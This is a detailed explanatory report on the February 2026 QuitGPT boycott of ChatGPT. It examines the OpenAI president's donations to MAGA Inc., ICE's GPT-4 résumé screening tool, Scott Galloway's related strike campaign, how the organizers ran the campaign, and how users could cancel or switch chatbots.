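# How the QuitGPT boycott organized and spread online in February 2026

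## The donations and the immigration agency contract behind the boycott

The QuitGPT campaign asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and use other chatbots. A group of mostly young US activists started it in late January 2026. They objected to the $25 million that OpenAI's president and his wife had given to a political committee supporting Donald Trump, and to the US immigration agency's use of an OpenAI model.

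OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. A basic version is free. The Plus subscription, which allows heavier use, cost $20 a month in early 2026. By the beginning of March, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Most of them paid nothing, so they could leave but had no subscription to cancel. In MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*, a columnist who canceled a subscription wrote that OpenAI had reportedly taken in $13.1 billion in 2025 and that losing $20 would not hurt it.

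### The gifts to MAGA Inc.

MAGA Inc. is the main super PAC supporting Trump. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money directly to candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, so donations to it become public within months.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna each gave MAGA Inc. $12.5 million on the same day in September 2025. NBC News found the donations in FEC records, and The Independent carried its analysis. *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (Everything PR News, 2026) gives the date as 12 September. Neither of them had made a comparable donation before. Greg Brockman's largest earlier federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

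MAGA Inc. disclosed the money on 2 January 2026 in a report covering 1 July to 22 December 2025, a period in which it raised about $102 million. *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile* (Singh, 2026, Reuters) lists the three largest sources: $25 million from Brockman, $20 million from Foris DAX, which operates the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, and $11 million from the private equity investor Konstantin Sokolov. The Brockmans gave a little under a quarter of the total.

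That autumn the couple gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry. It backs candidates of both parties who want one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. The super PAC launched in August 2025 with Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as its backers, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. QuitGPT's organizers objected to both sets of gifts, but they based their slogan on the ones to MAGA Inc.

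### "Trump's biggest donor"

The actor Mark Ruffalo told his followers that "ChatGPT's president is Trump's biggest donor" (quoted in Townhall, 2026). Whether that is true depends on the period and on whether a married couple counts as one donor.

The slogan is right about MAGA Inc. for the second half of 2025 if the Brockmans are counted together, since they gave $5 million more than Foris DAX. It is wrong for the whole year, because MAGA Inc. (2025) reported $10 million from Foris DAX and nothing from either Brockman between January and June. Foris DAX gave another $20 million later in the year, for a total of $30 million, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, ranks it first. The Brockmans are second, tied with the combined donations of the pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chairman, Kelcy Warren, who gave $12.5 million each.

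| Source of money for MAGA Inc. | January to June 2025 | 1 July to 22 December 2025 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foris DAX (Crypto.com) | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | none | $25 million | $25 million |
| Energy Transfer and Kelcy Warren | $25 million | none | $25 million |
| All sources | $176.9 million | about $102 million | about $279 million |

Against the full year's receipts, the Brockmans' quarter shrinks to about 9 percent.

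The slogan is even less accurate if husband and wife are counted separately. Greg Brockman's own $12.5 million was less than Foris DAX gave in the same six months. It was also less than the $16 million that the investor Jeffrey Yass had given in the first half of the year, by the Brennan Center's count. If "biggest donor" isn't limited to a particular period, the claim is far off, because Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections.

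The organizers knew at least part of this. By early February, QuitGPT's website explained the phrase by saying that the Brockmans had given more than any other group in MAGA Inc.'s latest filing, and that only Crypto.com had given more over the whole of 2025. Both statements are accurate, but the same page also said that OpenAI's executives "are Trump's biggest donors", without specifying a time period or mentioning Crypto.com. Some supporters kept the qualification. One post from 12 February, which Townhall reproduced, called Brockman the biggest donor in the super PAC's "year-end report", which is defensible, unlike Ruffalo's version.

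The slogan is also out of date. Diane Hendricks, who owns a roofing supply company, and Miriam Adelson, the widow of a casino magnate, each gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in 2026, according to The Badger Project's *Hendricks gave $25M to MAGA Inc., her largest recorded political donation ever* (2026). The Brockmans had given that amount as a couple. Foris DAX's total had meanwhile reached $35 million.

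QuitGPT's site also told visitors that "they", meaning OpenAI's leaders, had given Trump 26 times more than any other major AI company. This second figure is harder to check because the organizers did not show how they calculated it. It would fit if they added the Brockmans' $25 million to the $1 million that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave to Trump's 2025 inaugural fund, then divided the total by a rival's gift of $1 million. The figure would then compare the private giving of three people with the giving of a company. It also leaves out Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, although the organizers agreed elsewhere on the page that his company was "way worse".

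The organizers missed a donation that would have helped their case. MAGA Inc.'s filing for the first half of 2025 lists $5 million from Tools for Humanity, a company that Altman co-founded. Adding that to the Brockmans' $25 million would bring the total to $30 million, the same as Crypto.com's. This would be a generous count, since Tools for Humanity is a separate business from OpenAI.

### How OpenAI and Brockman answered

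According to Everything PR News, OpenAI replied that it has not donated to any super PAC and has no political committee funded by employees. The company also said that employees who take part in politics act and speak only for themselves.

Because the donations were personal, some of the campaign's wording was inaccurate. The organizers wrote, for example, that "OpenAI is the top spender" behind the AI super PAC, when the donors were the Brockmans. This is a weaker objection to the boycott itself, which called on OpenAI's executives to stop giving to Trump, Republicans and Leading the Future. The organizers wanted to make Greg Brockman's private giving expensive for his company, and that reasoning does not depend on subscription fees going to MAGA Inc. Establishing who made the donations does not settle whether the boycott is fair to OpenAI.

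Brockman told Wired that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, an article openly hostile to him. A September 2025 Pew poll cited by Gizmodo supports his claim about public opinion, with 57 percent of Americans rating AI's risks to society as high. He presented the donations as part of making AI benefit everyone and said he was on "Team Humanity". In another statement, he said that he and Anna had become politically active in 2025 to support dialogue between the government and the technology industry, and policies that advance American innovation.

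This explanation easily accounts for the money given to Leading the Future, which exists to influence AI policy, but it fits the MAGA Inc. donation less well. Donors to a president's super PAC cannot support his AI policy alone, because their money strengthens a president who also has policies on immigration, policing and elections. Critics saw a simpler motive. Field (2026), in *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor*, described the gifts as part of a series of attempts by technology executives to get close to an administration that was promoting their industry. According to Everything PR News, the Brockmans donated eight days after Greg Brockman dined at the White House with other AI executives. The timing is suggestive, but it does not show what he wanted from the gift.

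### The shootings in Minneapolis

The talk with Wired seems to have taken place before immigration enforcement became the most heated subject in US politics. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, is part of the federal Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS was running a large enforcement operation in Minneapolis that January. An ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good there on 7 January, and federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti there on 24 January.

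An operation aimed at immigrants had now killed two Americans in less than three weeks, and the debate shifted from immigration policy to what federal agents could lawfully do to anyone. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) quoted Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, on the "significant, widespread questions about the legality" of the department's actions. Wired went back to Brockman to ask about the killings. He did not comment on them directly, but said AI was "a uniting technology".

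Brockman had made his gift four months before the first shooting, so it was not an endorsement of what happened in Minneapolis. But when people learned of these events mattered more to the boycott than when they happened. The filing had been public since 2 January. Field's report for the technology site The Verge came out on 26 January, two days after Pretti's death, and on 28 January DHS published a document that named an OpenAI model in use at ICE. Within five days of Pretti's death, a person angry about Minneapolis could read about Brockman's gift and ICE's use of OpenAI's technology, and could respond by cancelling a ChatGPT subscription. Other things also encouraged the boycott, including a video by the marketing professor Scott Galloway and users' complaints about ChatGPT's quality, but these events supplied the political case.

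### The résumé tool

The document of 28 January was DHS's inventory of the ways it uses AI. Federal agencies have to publish one every year under a 2020 executive order that Congress later wrote into law. DHS's inventory had more than 200 entries, and law enforcement was the most common purpose, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). ICE had added 25 uses since the previous summer.

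One of ICE's entries was an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool". According to FedScoop, the tool uses GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to review job applicants' résumés and give each candidate a score. ICE gave January 2026 as the starting date.

DHS classed the tool as "high-impact", which under the Trump administration's rules means that its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must meet minimum safeguards for such systems, and had to stop using any that failed to meet them by April 2026. ICE was still working on the pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review and monitoring plan. The entry gives a January start but lists the "pre-deployment" testing as unfinished, so it is unclear whether the tool had yet scored any real applicants.

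The claim on QuitGPT's website that GPT-4 powers ICE's résumé screening tool is accurate, although it is unclear how far along the tool was. Hiring matters because it determines who carries a badge and a gun. But Ruffalo's shorter version, "their tech powers ICE", goes well beyond the evidence. The entry concerns people applying to work for ICE, and does not show an OpenAI model choosing whom to arrest, finding an address or identifying a face.

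ICE has other tools for those jobs. One, called ELITE, comes from the data company Palantir and uses generative AI to extract information such as addresses from criminal records and warrants, for use by deportation officers. Another, Mobile Fortify, is a phone app that agents use to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. FedScoop does not connect either tool with OpenAI. ICE also uses a Palantir system to sort incoming tips, and that system runs on commercial language models whose makers FedScoop does not name. OpenAI could be among them, but the résumé tool is not evidence that it is. A tool's absence from a federal inventory is also weak evidence that an agency does not use it, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found most of the early inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

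People who spoke of OpenAI's "ICE contract" assumed a direct deal between the company and the agency, which the inventory entry does not establish. FedScoop does not report one, and agencies can obtain OpenAI's models through other suppliers, including Microsoft's cloud service.

Critics also linked the tool to a failure at the agency. In the autumn of 2025, ICE used AI to identify recruits who were already law enforcement officers and so needed only four weeks of online training. Two sources told NBC News, in a report that The Independent carried, that the software put everyone with the word "officer" in their résumé into that group. Applicants without police experience should have taken an eight-week course in person. FedScoop could not establish whether the software was the GPT-4 tool. ICE listed that tool as starting in January, some months after the mistake, which suggests it was different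 software.

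## Late January: who started QuitGPT and whether it was leaderless

In the last days of January 2026, dozens of left-leaning teenagers and twentysomethings from across the United States came together to organize QuitGPT. Michelle Kim reported in MIT Technology Review on 10 February that many were experienced campaigners. That probably explains how they had a website listing their grievances, demands and a contact address by 3 February, ten days after Alex Pretti's death.

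The QuitGPT organizers described themselves on their site as "a group of democracy activists" worried about AI companies' part in the rise of authoritarianism. *ChatGPT*, a page from the British ethical shopping magazine Ethical Consumer, repeats the description. The demands covered donations to any Republican, which made them partisan even though the description sounds nonpartisan.

Kim traced the group's inspiration to a video by Scott Galloway, who teaches marketing at New York University and co-hosts the podcast Pivot. Galloway argued that canceling ChatGPT could change how the government behaved in Minneapolis.

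### From a canceled subscription to the White House

In the video, Galloway and Swisher discussed how Americans could use their spending to put pressure on the government. beSpacific's *Galloway, Swisher Explain How You Can Stop Government Overreach* quotes Galloway calling for an "economic strike", a short, coordinated refusal to spend. Galloway (2026) made the full case in writing on 30 January in *Resist and Unsubscribe*.

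He began by arguing that Trump responds to falling markets but not to protest or outrage, and gave two recent examples. When Trump announced steep tariffs in April 2025, turmoil in the bond market led the administration to pause most of them for 90 days. When Trump threatened European countries over Greenland in January 2026, markets fell again and he backed down.

The strikers therefore had to choose spending cuts that would move markets. Galloway wrote that nothing would happen if L'Oréal lost 2 percent of its revenue, but that investors would notice if OpenAI did, because they had bet so much on AI. Seven technology companies made up more than a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, and their share prices depended on strong results.

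Galloway saw a boycott of ChatGPT as the quickest way to put pressure on Trump. In the video, he predicted that if OpenAI had to announce that subscriptions had "fallen off a cliff", the damage would spread to Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI runs on, and to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The heads of such companies have influence with Trump, and Galloway expected that they would object and that Trump would then withdraw the masked agents from American cities.

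Galloway also had a version for the whole economy. Consumer spending accounts for more than two-thirds of US economic output, and the top tenth of households by income do about half of that spending. Those households therefore account for about a third of output, so if they alone spent 3 percent less, output would fall by about 1 percent. He acknowledged that this simple calculation ignores knock-on effects, imports and people buying something else instead.

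The argument about ChatGPT is weakest when applied to OpenAI itself. The company was still private in February 2026, with no public share price and no duty to publish its subscriber numbers, so it could have lost many customers without announcing it. The boycott would also have had to be large. OpenAI reportedly took in $13.1 billion in 2025, and cutting that by 2 percent, or $262 million, would have required about 1.1 million people to give up a $20 monthly subscription for a year. Galloway put the paying share at 5 percent of more than 800 million users, or at least 40 million subscribers, so nearly 3 percent of them would have had to leave.

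His examples of Trump retreating don't quite match the plan either. Investors sold in April 2025 because they feared the tariffs, so Trump could reassure them by suspending the tariffs. Investors who sold technology shares in February 2026 would have been worried about losing customers. Trump would have had to accept that his immigration policy was driving those customers away and that changing it would bring them back.

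### Resist and Unsubscribe

Galloway ran his own campaign, also called Resist and Unsubscribe, which asked people to begin a month-long strike on 1 February. He told Fortune that he was prompted by hearing Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security secretary, describe Pretti as a "domestic terrorist".

The website for Scott Galloway's Resist and Unsubscribe campaign linked directly to companies' cancellation pages. Open Culture's *Scott Galloway Unveils “Resist and Unsubscribe,” an Action Plan for Consumers* (2026) lists seven companies in the site's "Ground Zero" section at launch: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Netflix and OpenAI. By the end of the month, Galloway had added Paramount+, Uber and X, bringing the total to ten, according to Stoller's *Your spend as a ‘weapon’* (2026) in Fortune.

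A second section, the "Blast Zone", covered companies that Galloway accused of enabling ICE. One was the phone company AT&T, which Resist and Unsubscribe said had a $90 million award for network and computing work at the agency. Galloway had picked the Ground Zero companies for their influence on the economy and the president. When readers questioned his choices, he replied that he would "rather be effective than right".

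In *The Algebra of Resistance*, Galloway described promoting the strike through two and a half weeks of broadcast appearances, including interviews with Christiane Amanpour and Anderson Cooper. By 28 February, a counter on the site displayed a figure of about $248 million a year in revenue lost to the strike.

That figure was an estimate from web traffic. Galloway took the site's page views, assumed that 5 percent of visitors canceled something, and counted two subscriptions and $30 a month in lost revenue for each of them. A total of $248 million implies about 14 million page views and 690,000 people canceling. The page views were measured, but the number of people canceling depends entirely on the assumed 5 percent. Fortune did not verify the total.

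Galloway told Stoller that the campaign was a "modest-to-tangible success". He said staff at the companies were discussing it in product meetings and cafeterias, but boards were not yet doing so.

### What QuitGPT changed

QuitGPT's organizers took one target from Galloway's list and changed the reasoning behind it. Galloway wanted spending on AI to fall, so he told readers in his essay to cancel both ChatGPT and Claude, the chatbot made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. QuitGPT's organizers encouraged people to switch chatbots instead. A subscriber who moves from ChatGPT to Claude still pays for AI, and Anthropic still needs chips to serve that subscriber, so switching would do very little damage to Nvidia.

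The organizers were relying more on deterrence. They wrote on their site that if they could "make an example of ChatGPT", other chief executives would think twice before siding with Trump. This required OpenAI to suffer visibly, but it did not require the stock market to fall. The organizers thought OpenAI was vulnerable because it was losing market share and, by their account, losing three times as much money as it earned.

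A single target also made the boycott simpler to join. The organizers explained this in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published after the Pentagon deal by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information of public interest. They cited the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who says the most effective consumer boycotts are narrow and easy. Resist and Unsubscribe was easy enough but not narrow, since it had ten main targets and a further list of ICE contractors.

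The organizers told Psst.org that Galloway had since refocused his whole campaign on ChatGPT, partly because of QuitGPT. He must have done so fairly late, because on 28 February Stoller was still describing a campaign against ten companies.

### Two accounts of the origin

In the Psst.org interview, the organizers said "the spark was really the Greg Brockman donation", which they thought should have been a huge story. They complained about it to friends, found that the friends were willing to switch chatbots, and made an Instagram post or two. They mentioned Galloway only as a later collaborator. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* also describes the donation as the tipping point for many organizers, and ICE's résumé tool as the tipping point for others.

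The donation cannot be the whole explanation, because it had been public since 2 January and the group came together only after the two killings in Minneapolis, The Verge's report on the donation and Galloway's video. The activists most likely took their grievance against OpenAI from the donation and their method from Galloway.

Kim's account also deserves more weight on the order of events because she published it within about two weeks of the founding. The organizers gave theirs after the campaign had grown much larger, when they had less reason to present it as an offshoot of someone else's idea. Some later coverage put the start even earlier. The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) dates the campaign's momentum from the start of January, which fits the MAGA Inc. filing but predates the group.

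### Signal, Discord and the organizer who stayed anonymous

The founders drew some of their first recruits from existing activist networks. Simon Rosenblum-Larson, an activist who spoke to Kim under his own name, came to the campaign through group chats on Signal, a messaging app that encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. Such chats let a new campaign quickly find people who already know how to organize, without attracting public attention.

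They are less useful for recruiting strangers, because members usually have to let newcomers in. By 17 February the organizers had put an invitation to their Discord server on the website. Discord is a chat service, and a server is a set of chat rooms with a shared membership. Anyone who read the site could then join and, in the organizers' words, "brainstorm together" with them, even if they had no activist friends.

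Another organizer spoke to Kim only on condition of anonymity, for fear that OpenAI would retaliate. The organizer pointed to the subpoenas OpenAI had sent to advocates at nonprofits during its court fight with Elon Musk, partly to find out whether Musk was funding its critics. These legal demands for documents or testimony can be slow and expensive to answer, even for people who have done nothing wrong. The organizers of a boycott aimed at OpenAI's revenue could reasonably expect similar treatment.

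By mid-February, the organizers had acknowledged on the QuitGPT site that some of them had spoken publicly and others were anonymous. They later told Psst.org that no company had explicitly threatened them, but that attackers had hacked the website and taken it down three or four times. They did not identify the attackers, so the attacks are not evidence of retaliation by OpenAI.

### Was it leaderless?

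Some of the organizers were unnamed, so an outsider could easily conclude that nobody was in charge. Most journalists used milder words than "leaderless".

Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) calls the campaign "decentralized" because it spread through Reddit, Instagram and dedicated websites. But a message written by one central group can also spread that way. The same article repeatedly cites the campaign's "organizers" and describes a move from anonymous threads to "organized activism".

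TechRadar's phrase, "a loose coalition of activists and digital organizers", is more accurate because it describes the founders themselves and fits what Kim found.

"Grassroots" was the most common label for QuitGPT. TechRadar, Tom's Guide and Psst.org used it, as did *Quit ChatGPT* (Bregman, 2026), a Guardian article urging readers to join the boycott. The word fits if it means that private citizens started the campaign, rather than a party or a company. But many grassroots campaigns have formal leaders and offices, so the label does not establish who was in charge. FOX 13, a local television station, instead called QuitGPT "an organization".

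"Leaderless" is a stronger claim than any of these. It means that no named person or body directs the people taking part. How well it fits depends on whether it describes the website and accounts, the demands, or the boycott itself.

A core group plainly ran the website and the accounts. In text online by 3 February, the organizers invited other organizations to join "the organizing committee" and gave a single contact address. A campaign with a committee has at least some people who decide what goes on its website. The organizers also said the committee was "open to all", so the leadership was not closed.

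By its 17 February version, QuitGPT had replaced the reference to the committee with the invitation to Discord. The organizers may have dissolved the committee or just stopped advertising it. The new wording addressed individuals instead of organizations, which suited a campaign that was suddenly attracting thousands of strangers. It still distinguished "us", the organizers, from visitors who might like to help.

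The core group remained active for months. An unnamed spokesperson answered The New Arab's questions in April. In June the group issued a statement about OpenAI's reported plans to go public, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Later in the year, "the organizers of QuitGPT" introduced themselves by that name on *Bleeding the Future*, their website for a new campaign against the super PAC Leading the Future. They had convened a coalition of more than 50 organizations and written a pledge for politicians to sign. This later activity is weaker evidence about January, since a campaign can become more organized as it grows, but it is consistent with the committee of early February.

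The same people set the demands and changed them on behalf of everyone else. The website listed one set of conditions for ending the campaign, and there is no sign that the organizers put them to a vote of the people who had signed up. Between 3 and 17 February, they replaced the heading "Stop Buying Elections" with "Stop Funding ICE and Authoritarianism" but left the demand beneath it unchanged. After the Pentagon deal, they added conditions about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

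That authority was limited, as the organizers' wording reflects. They promised to "stop pushing the boycott" once OpenAI's executives met the demands, but they could not promise to end it, because people left ChatGPT for their own reasons. These included the advertisements OpenAI was introducing and the loss of GPT-4o, an older model that many users were fond of. A pledge from Greg Brockman to stop donating would not have brought those people back.

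People could cancel their subscriptions, post screenshots and persuade friends without contacting the organizers. On Lemmy, a network of independently run forums similar to Reddit, a user called Beep linked to the campaign's website in a post titled *A "QuitGPT" campaign is urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions*, which drew 148 comments. Posts like this are only modest evidence that people acted independently of the organizers, because an organizer could have written them under a pseudonym.

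The student groups that appeared later are better evidence on whether the campaign was leaderless, because the organizers themselves said where the initiative came from. They told Psst.org that some Minnesota high school students had wanted to campaign, and said, "It wasn't our idea initially". A spokesperson quoted by The New Arab likewise described students approaching the campaign about petitions at their own universities. But the organizers did decide to "activate" the Minnesota students, who went on to hand out stickers and flyers at a protest.

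QuitGPT was led by a small group that wrote the text, ran the accounts, chose the demands and spoke to the press. "Leaderless" is a fair description only of the boycotters, whom nobody could command. The lack of a public figurehead was probably the main reason the campaign looked leaderless.

### Suspicions about a rival company

Some of QuitGPT's organizers hid their names while sending OpenAI's customers to its competitors, which could raise suspicion that a rival AI company was behind the campaign. OpenAI had already looked into a similar possibility with its subpoenas about Musk. But Musk would have been an unlikely backer of QuitGPT, since the organizers asked people not to use his company's chatbot, Grok, and objected mainly to money given to Trump.

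Anthropic and Google had more to gain, because the organizers named Claude and Gemini as acceptable replacements. But the recommendation was grudging, which would be odd if either company had paid for the campaign. Both the early and the mid-February versions of the site put an open-source or privacy-minded chatbot ahead of Claude and Gemini. By 17 February the organizers had added a warning that larger companies were doing much more than smaller ones to enable authoritarianism.

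Anthropic eventually benefited. FOX 13 reported that its app reached the top of Apple's App Store around the beginning of March. But that was a month after QuitGPT began, and by then the company was in the news for its own dispute with the Pentagon. Gaining from a boycott is also different from organizing one. A hidden backer remains possible, as with any campaign run by anonymous organizers, but no public evidence points to one.

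Little is known about how the campaign was funded. The organizers named no funder in either version of the website, and the subject did not come up in the Psst.org interview. They may not have needed much money at first, since a simple website is cheap, Instagram accounts and Discord servers are free, and the founders already knew how to campaign. Months later, the organizers gained well-established allies, including Indivisible and the Sunrise Movement, through the coalition behind Bleeding the Future. That was a different campaign, and the groups' listing on its website is not evidence that any of them paid for QuitGPT's launch.

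## The website: what it asked people to do and which chatbots it suggested

In February 2026, quitgpt.org had the headline "OpenAI Execs are Trump's Biggest Donors", a running total of participants, a sign-up form, and a list of questions and answers. The instructions accompanying the headline included "Delete ChatGPT" and "Cancel your subscription", according to a link preview in Beep's Lemmy post of about 12 February.

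Two copies of the text survive on unrelated mirror sites, one from about 3 February and the other from about 17 February. The organizers could have made the changes between the two copies on any day in those two weeks.

### Signing up

On 13 February, Futurism reported that the site offered three main ways to take part: quitting ChatGPT, canceling a paid subscription, or sharing the boycott on social media. Visitors could choose more than one. In *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a late-February discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed out that only one of the boxes read "I cancelled my subscription". People who had never paid for ChatGPT could honestly sign up, which made the campaign easier to join but also made the total at the top of the page harder to interpret.

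People who completed the form saw the message "You're In. Welcome to the movement. Now spread the word." They were probably most willing to publicize the boycott just after committing to it.

The site also listed complaints that had little to do with Trump. QuitGPT accused OpenAI of worsening psychosis, encouraging people to fall in love with a chatbot, preparing to show advertisements, lobbying for data centers regardless of their effect on the environment, and abandoning its nonprofit mission. The organizers cited an OpenAI estimate that about half a million weekly users showed signs of mania or psychosis. That is less than one in a thousand of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users, and the estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

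The organizers described GPT-4o as among the worst models for reinforcing delusions, but also blamed OpenAI for the "emotional breakdowns" that followed its removal. Both complaints could be valid, since removing a harmful model can still hurt people who depend on it. But the organizers did not explain what OpenAI should have done instead.

### Why the organizers thought a boycott could work

The organizers wrote, "ChatGPT is the biggest chatbot in the world, but that advantage is fragile." They gave four reasons: OpenAI was losing money, ChatGPT was losing market share, its users were mostly young and progressive, and many of those users did not know about the alternatives. They concluded that a boycott could "push OpenAI over the edge". The wording of this argument had barely changed by early March, when Common Dreams quoted it.

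The site's text gave no figure for the fall in ChatGPT's market share. Rutger Bregman wrote in a LinkedIn post, which opened the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, that it had dropped from 69 to 45 percent in a year. A company can lose share and still gain users in a growing market, so his figures are better evidence that people had alternatives than that OpenAI was in trouble.

The organizers probably overstated OpenAI's losses. They wrote that it was losing three times as much as it earned, whereas Bregman wrote that it was spending $3 for every $1 it earned, a loss of $2. Neither ratio fits the $14 billion that Bregman expected OpenAI to lose in 2026. That loss would imply revenue of $7 billion by his ratio and less than $5 billion by theirs, but OpenAI had reportedly taken in $13.1 billion the year before. If the $14 billion is right, OpenAI was losing roughly $1 for every $1 it earned.

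Even so, a company losing that much needs investors' money to pay its bills, and Bregman argued that investors were watching its subscriber numbers closely. This is the most plausible part of the theory. A drop in subscriptions too small to matter to OpenAI's annual revenue could still make it harder for the company to raise money, but only if investors noticed the drop and expected it to last.

The theory works less well for people who used ChatGPT for free. One of them asked in the same forum discussion whether leaving might help OpenAI, because the company would spend less on computing. The organizers did not address this on the site. Bregman advised free users to delete the app because their conversations still benefited the company. OpenAI can indeed use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models, depending on the user's settings, and advertising gave it a way to make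 money from people who did not subscribe. But losing a free user would still have done OpenAI much less financial harm than losing a subscriber.

Bregman's historical case was thin. He compared the ChatGPT boycott with the one in Montgomery, Alabama, where protesters targeted one bus company in one city. A commenter objected that this was his only example, and that he had not shown that the boycott did much to end segregation. The person who started the discussion replied that people can rarely prove why a protest succeeded. That is fair, but it also means that one famous success is little help in predicting whether OpenAI could resist.

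### The condition for ending it

The organizers promised to stop promoting the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to ending all donations to Trump, Republicans and "their Big Tech SuperPAC", meaning Leading the Future. The executives could have met this demand with a public statement, without returning any money or changing ChatGPT. Anyone could have checked later FEC filings to see whether they had kept their word.

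The demand applied to "OpenAI executives", so read literally it did not cover Anna Brockman, who had given half of the $25 million. It also did not mention ICE, so OpenAI could have met it in full while the agency went on using GPT-4 to score job applicants. This omission became more obvious after QuitGPT put the unchanged demand under a new heading about ICE.

### Canceling, deleting and exporting

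"Delete ChatGPT" could mean removing the app from a phone or deleting an OpenAI account, and neither is a reliable way to stop paying. The site's questions and answers did not explain the difference. The table below is based on OpenAI's help pages as they stood in June 2026 and later, so some details may have differed in February.

| Action | Effect on payments | Effect on saved chats |
|---|---|---|
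| Cancel the subscription | Stops future renewals | None |
| Remove the app | None | None |
| Delete the account | Stops OpenAI's own charges, but not Apple's; OpenAI's pages disagree about Google Play | OpenAI deletes them within 30 days, with some exceptions |
| Export the chats | None | Gives the user a copy |

Subscribers have to cancel through the platform where they bought the subscription. According to OpenAI's *Canceling your ChatGPT subscription*, people who signed up on chatgpt.com open Settings, then Billing, and select Cancel. *How to Cancel Your ChatGPT Subscription*, by tobr, quotes older instructions that use the Account tab instead. People who subscribed through Apple cancel in the subscriptions list on their iPhone or iPad, and those who subscribed through Google Play cancel in Google Play, signed in to the Google account they paid with.

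Subscribers who cancel keep the paid features until the end of the period they have paid for, and they need to cancel at least 24 hours before the next billing date to avoid another charge. Someone who renewed on 9 February and canceled the next day would have kept Plus until 9 March, when OpenAI would have missed its first payment. Much of the revenue lost to February's cancellations would therefore have disappeared in March.

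Some subscribers could also tell OpenAI why they were leaving. When Alfred Stephen, a freelance software developer, canceled, OpenAI asked him in a survey what it could have done to keep him. He answered, "Don't support the fascist regime." Without such answers, OpenAI would have had trouble telling boycotters from customers who had lost interest.

Deleting the account is more drastic, and OpenAI's instructions were inconsistent about whether it also cancelled a subscription. In June, *How do I cancel my ChatGPT subscription?* said that deletion would cancel the subscription automatically, with no exception for app stores. *How to delete your account in the ChatGPT iOS app?* said that deletion would not cancel a subscription bought through Apple.

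OpenAI's *How to cancel a subscription in the ChatGPT Android app* said that deleting the account ended a Google Play subscription, but another OpenAI page about the same app said it did not. By September the company was telling Google Play customers to check for themselves. The safe course is to cancel the subscription before deleting the account, as Engadget's *How to cancel your ChatGPT subscription (and why you might want to)* also advises.

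Deleting a ChatGPT account is permanent. It also ends the account's access to OpenAI's other services, including the API that software developers use, according to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*. People can still use ChatGPT without an account.

People who want to keep their old conversations have to export them before deleting their account. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* warns that an export can take up to seven days to arrive. The download link expires after 24 hours and works only for someone signed in to the account that requested it. A boycotter who requested an export and deleted the account the same day could therefore have lost years of chats.

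Scott Galloway's Resist and Unsubscribe site linked to companies' cancellation pages. By March, it was also recommending QuitGPT to anyone who wanted to take only one action, although it mistakenly encouraged readers to "quit QuitGPT". Galloway's links made canceling quicker but did not help people choose a replacement. One reader of his January essay asked him to make leaving less painful by suggesting "viable alternatives", which QuitGPT's organizers were already doing.

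### The suggested replacements

Around 3 February, the organizers advised people who "really need a chatbot" to use an open-source model such as Confer. They added that "even Claude or Gemini are better than ChatGPT!" By about 17 February, they had replaced this advice with a list that described Confer, Alpine and Lumo as more private or open-source options, and Gemini and Claude as "corporate options". They had also removed a line elsewhere on the page that said many people thought Gemini and Claude were even better than ChatGPT.

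Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot* explains that Confer encrypts conversations with a key that stays on the user's device. The AI model still has to run on a server, where an operator could normally read what people type. According to heise online's *Confer*, Marlinspike prevents this by running the code in a sealed-off part of the server's hardware.

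The organizers were slightly imprecise in calling Confer an open-source model. Its program code is public, but heise online could not determine which AI model it used and could only assume it was an openly available one, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. If so, someone who left OpenAI for Confer could still be using a large technology company's model. But that company would not receive a subscription fee or see the conversations, which were the things a boycotter was most likely to care about.

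Lumo comes from Proton, a company known for encrypted email. *Private GPT Alternatives*, a page in the AlternativeTo software directory, describes it as an open-source assistant that does not keep logs or train on users' chats. Lumo stores saved conversations with "zero-access" encryption, so Proton cannot read them. The organizers did not explain what Alpine was.

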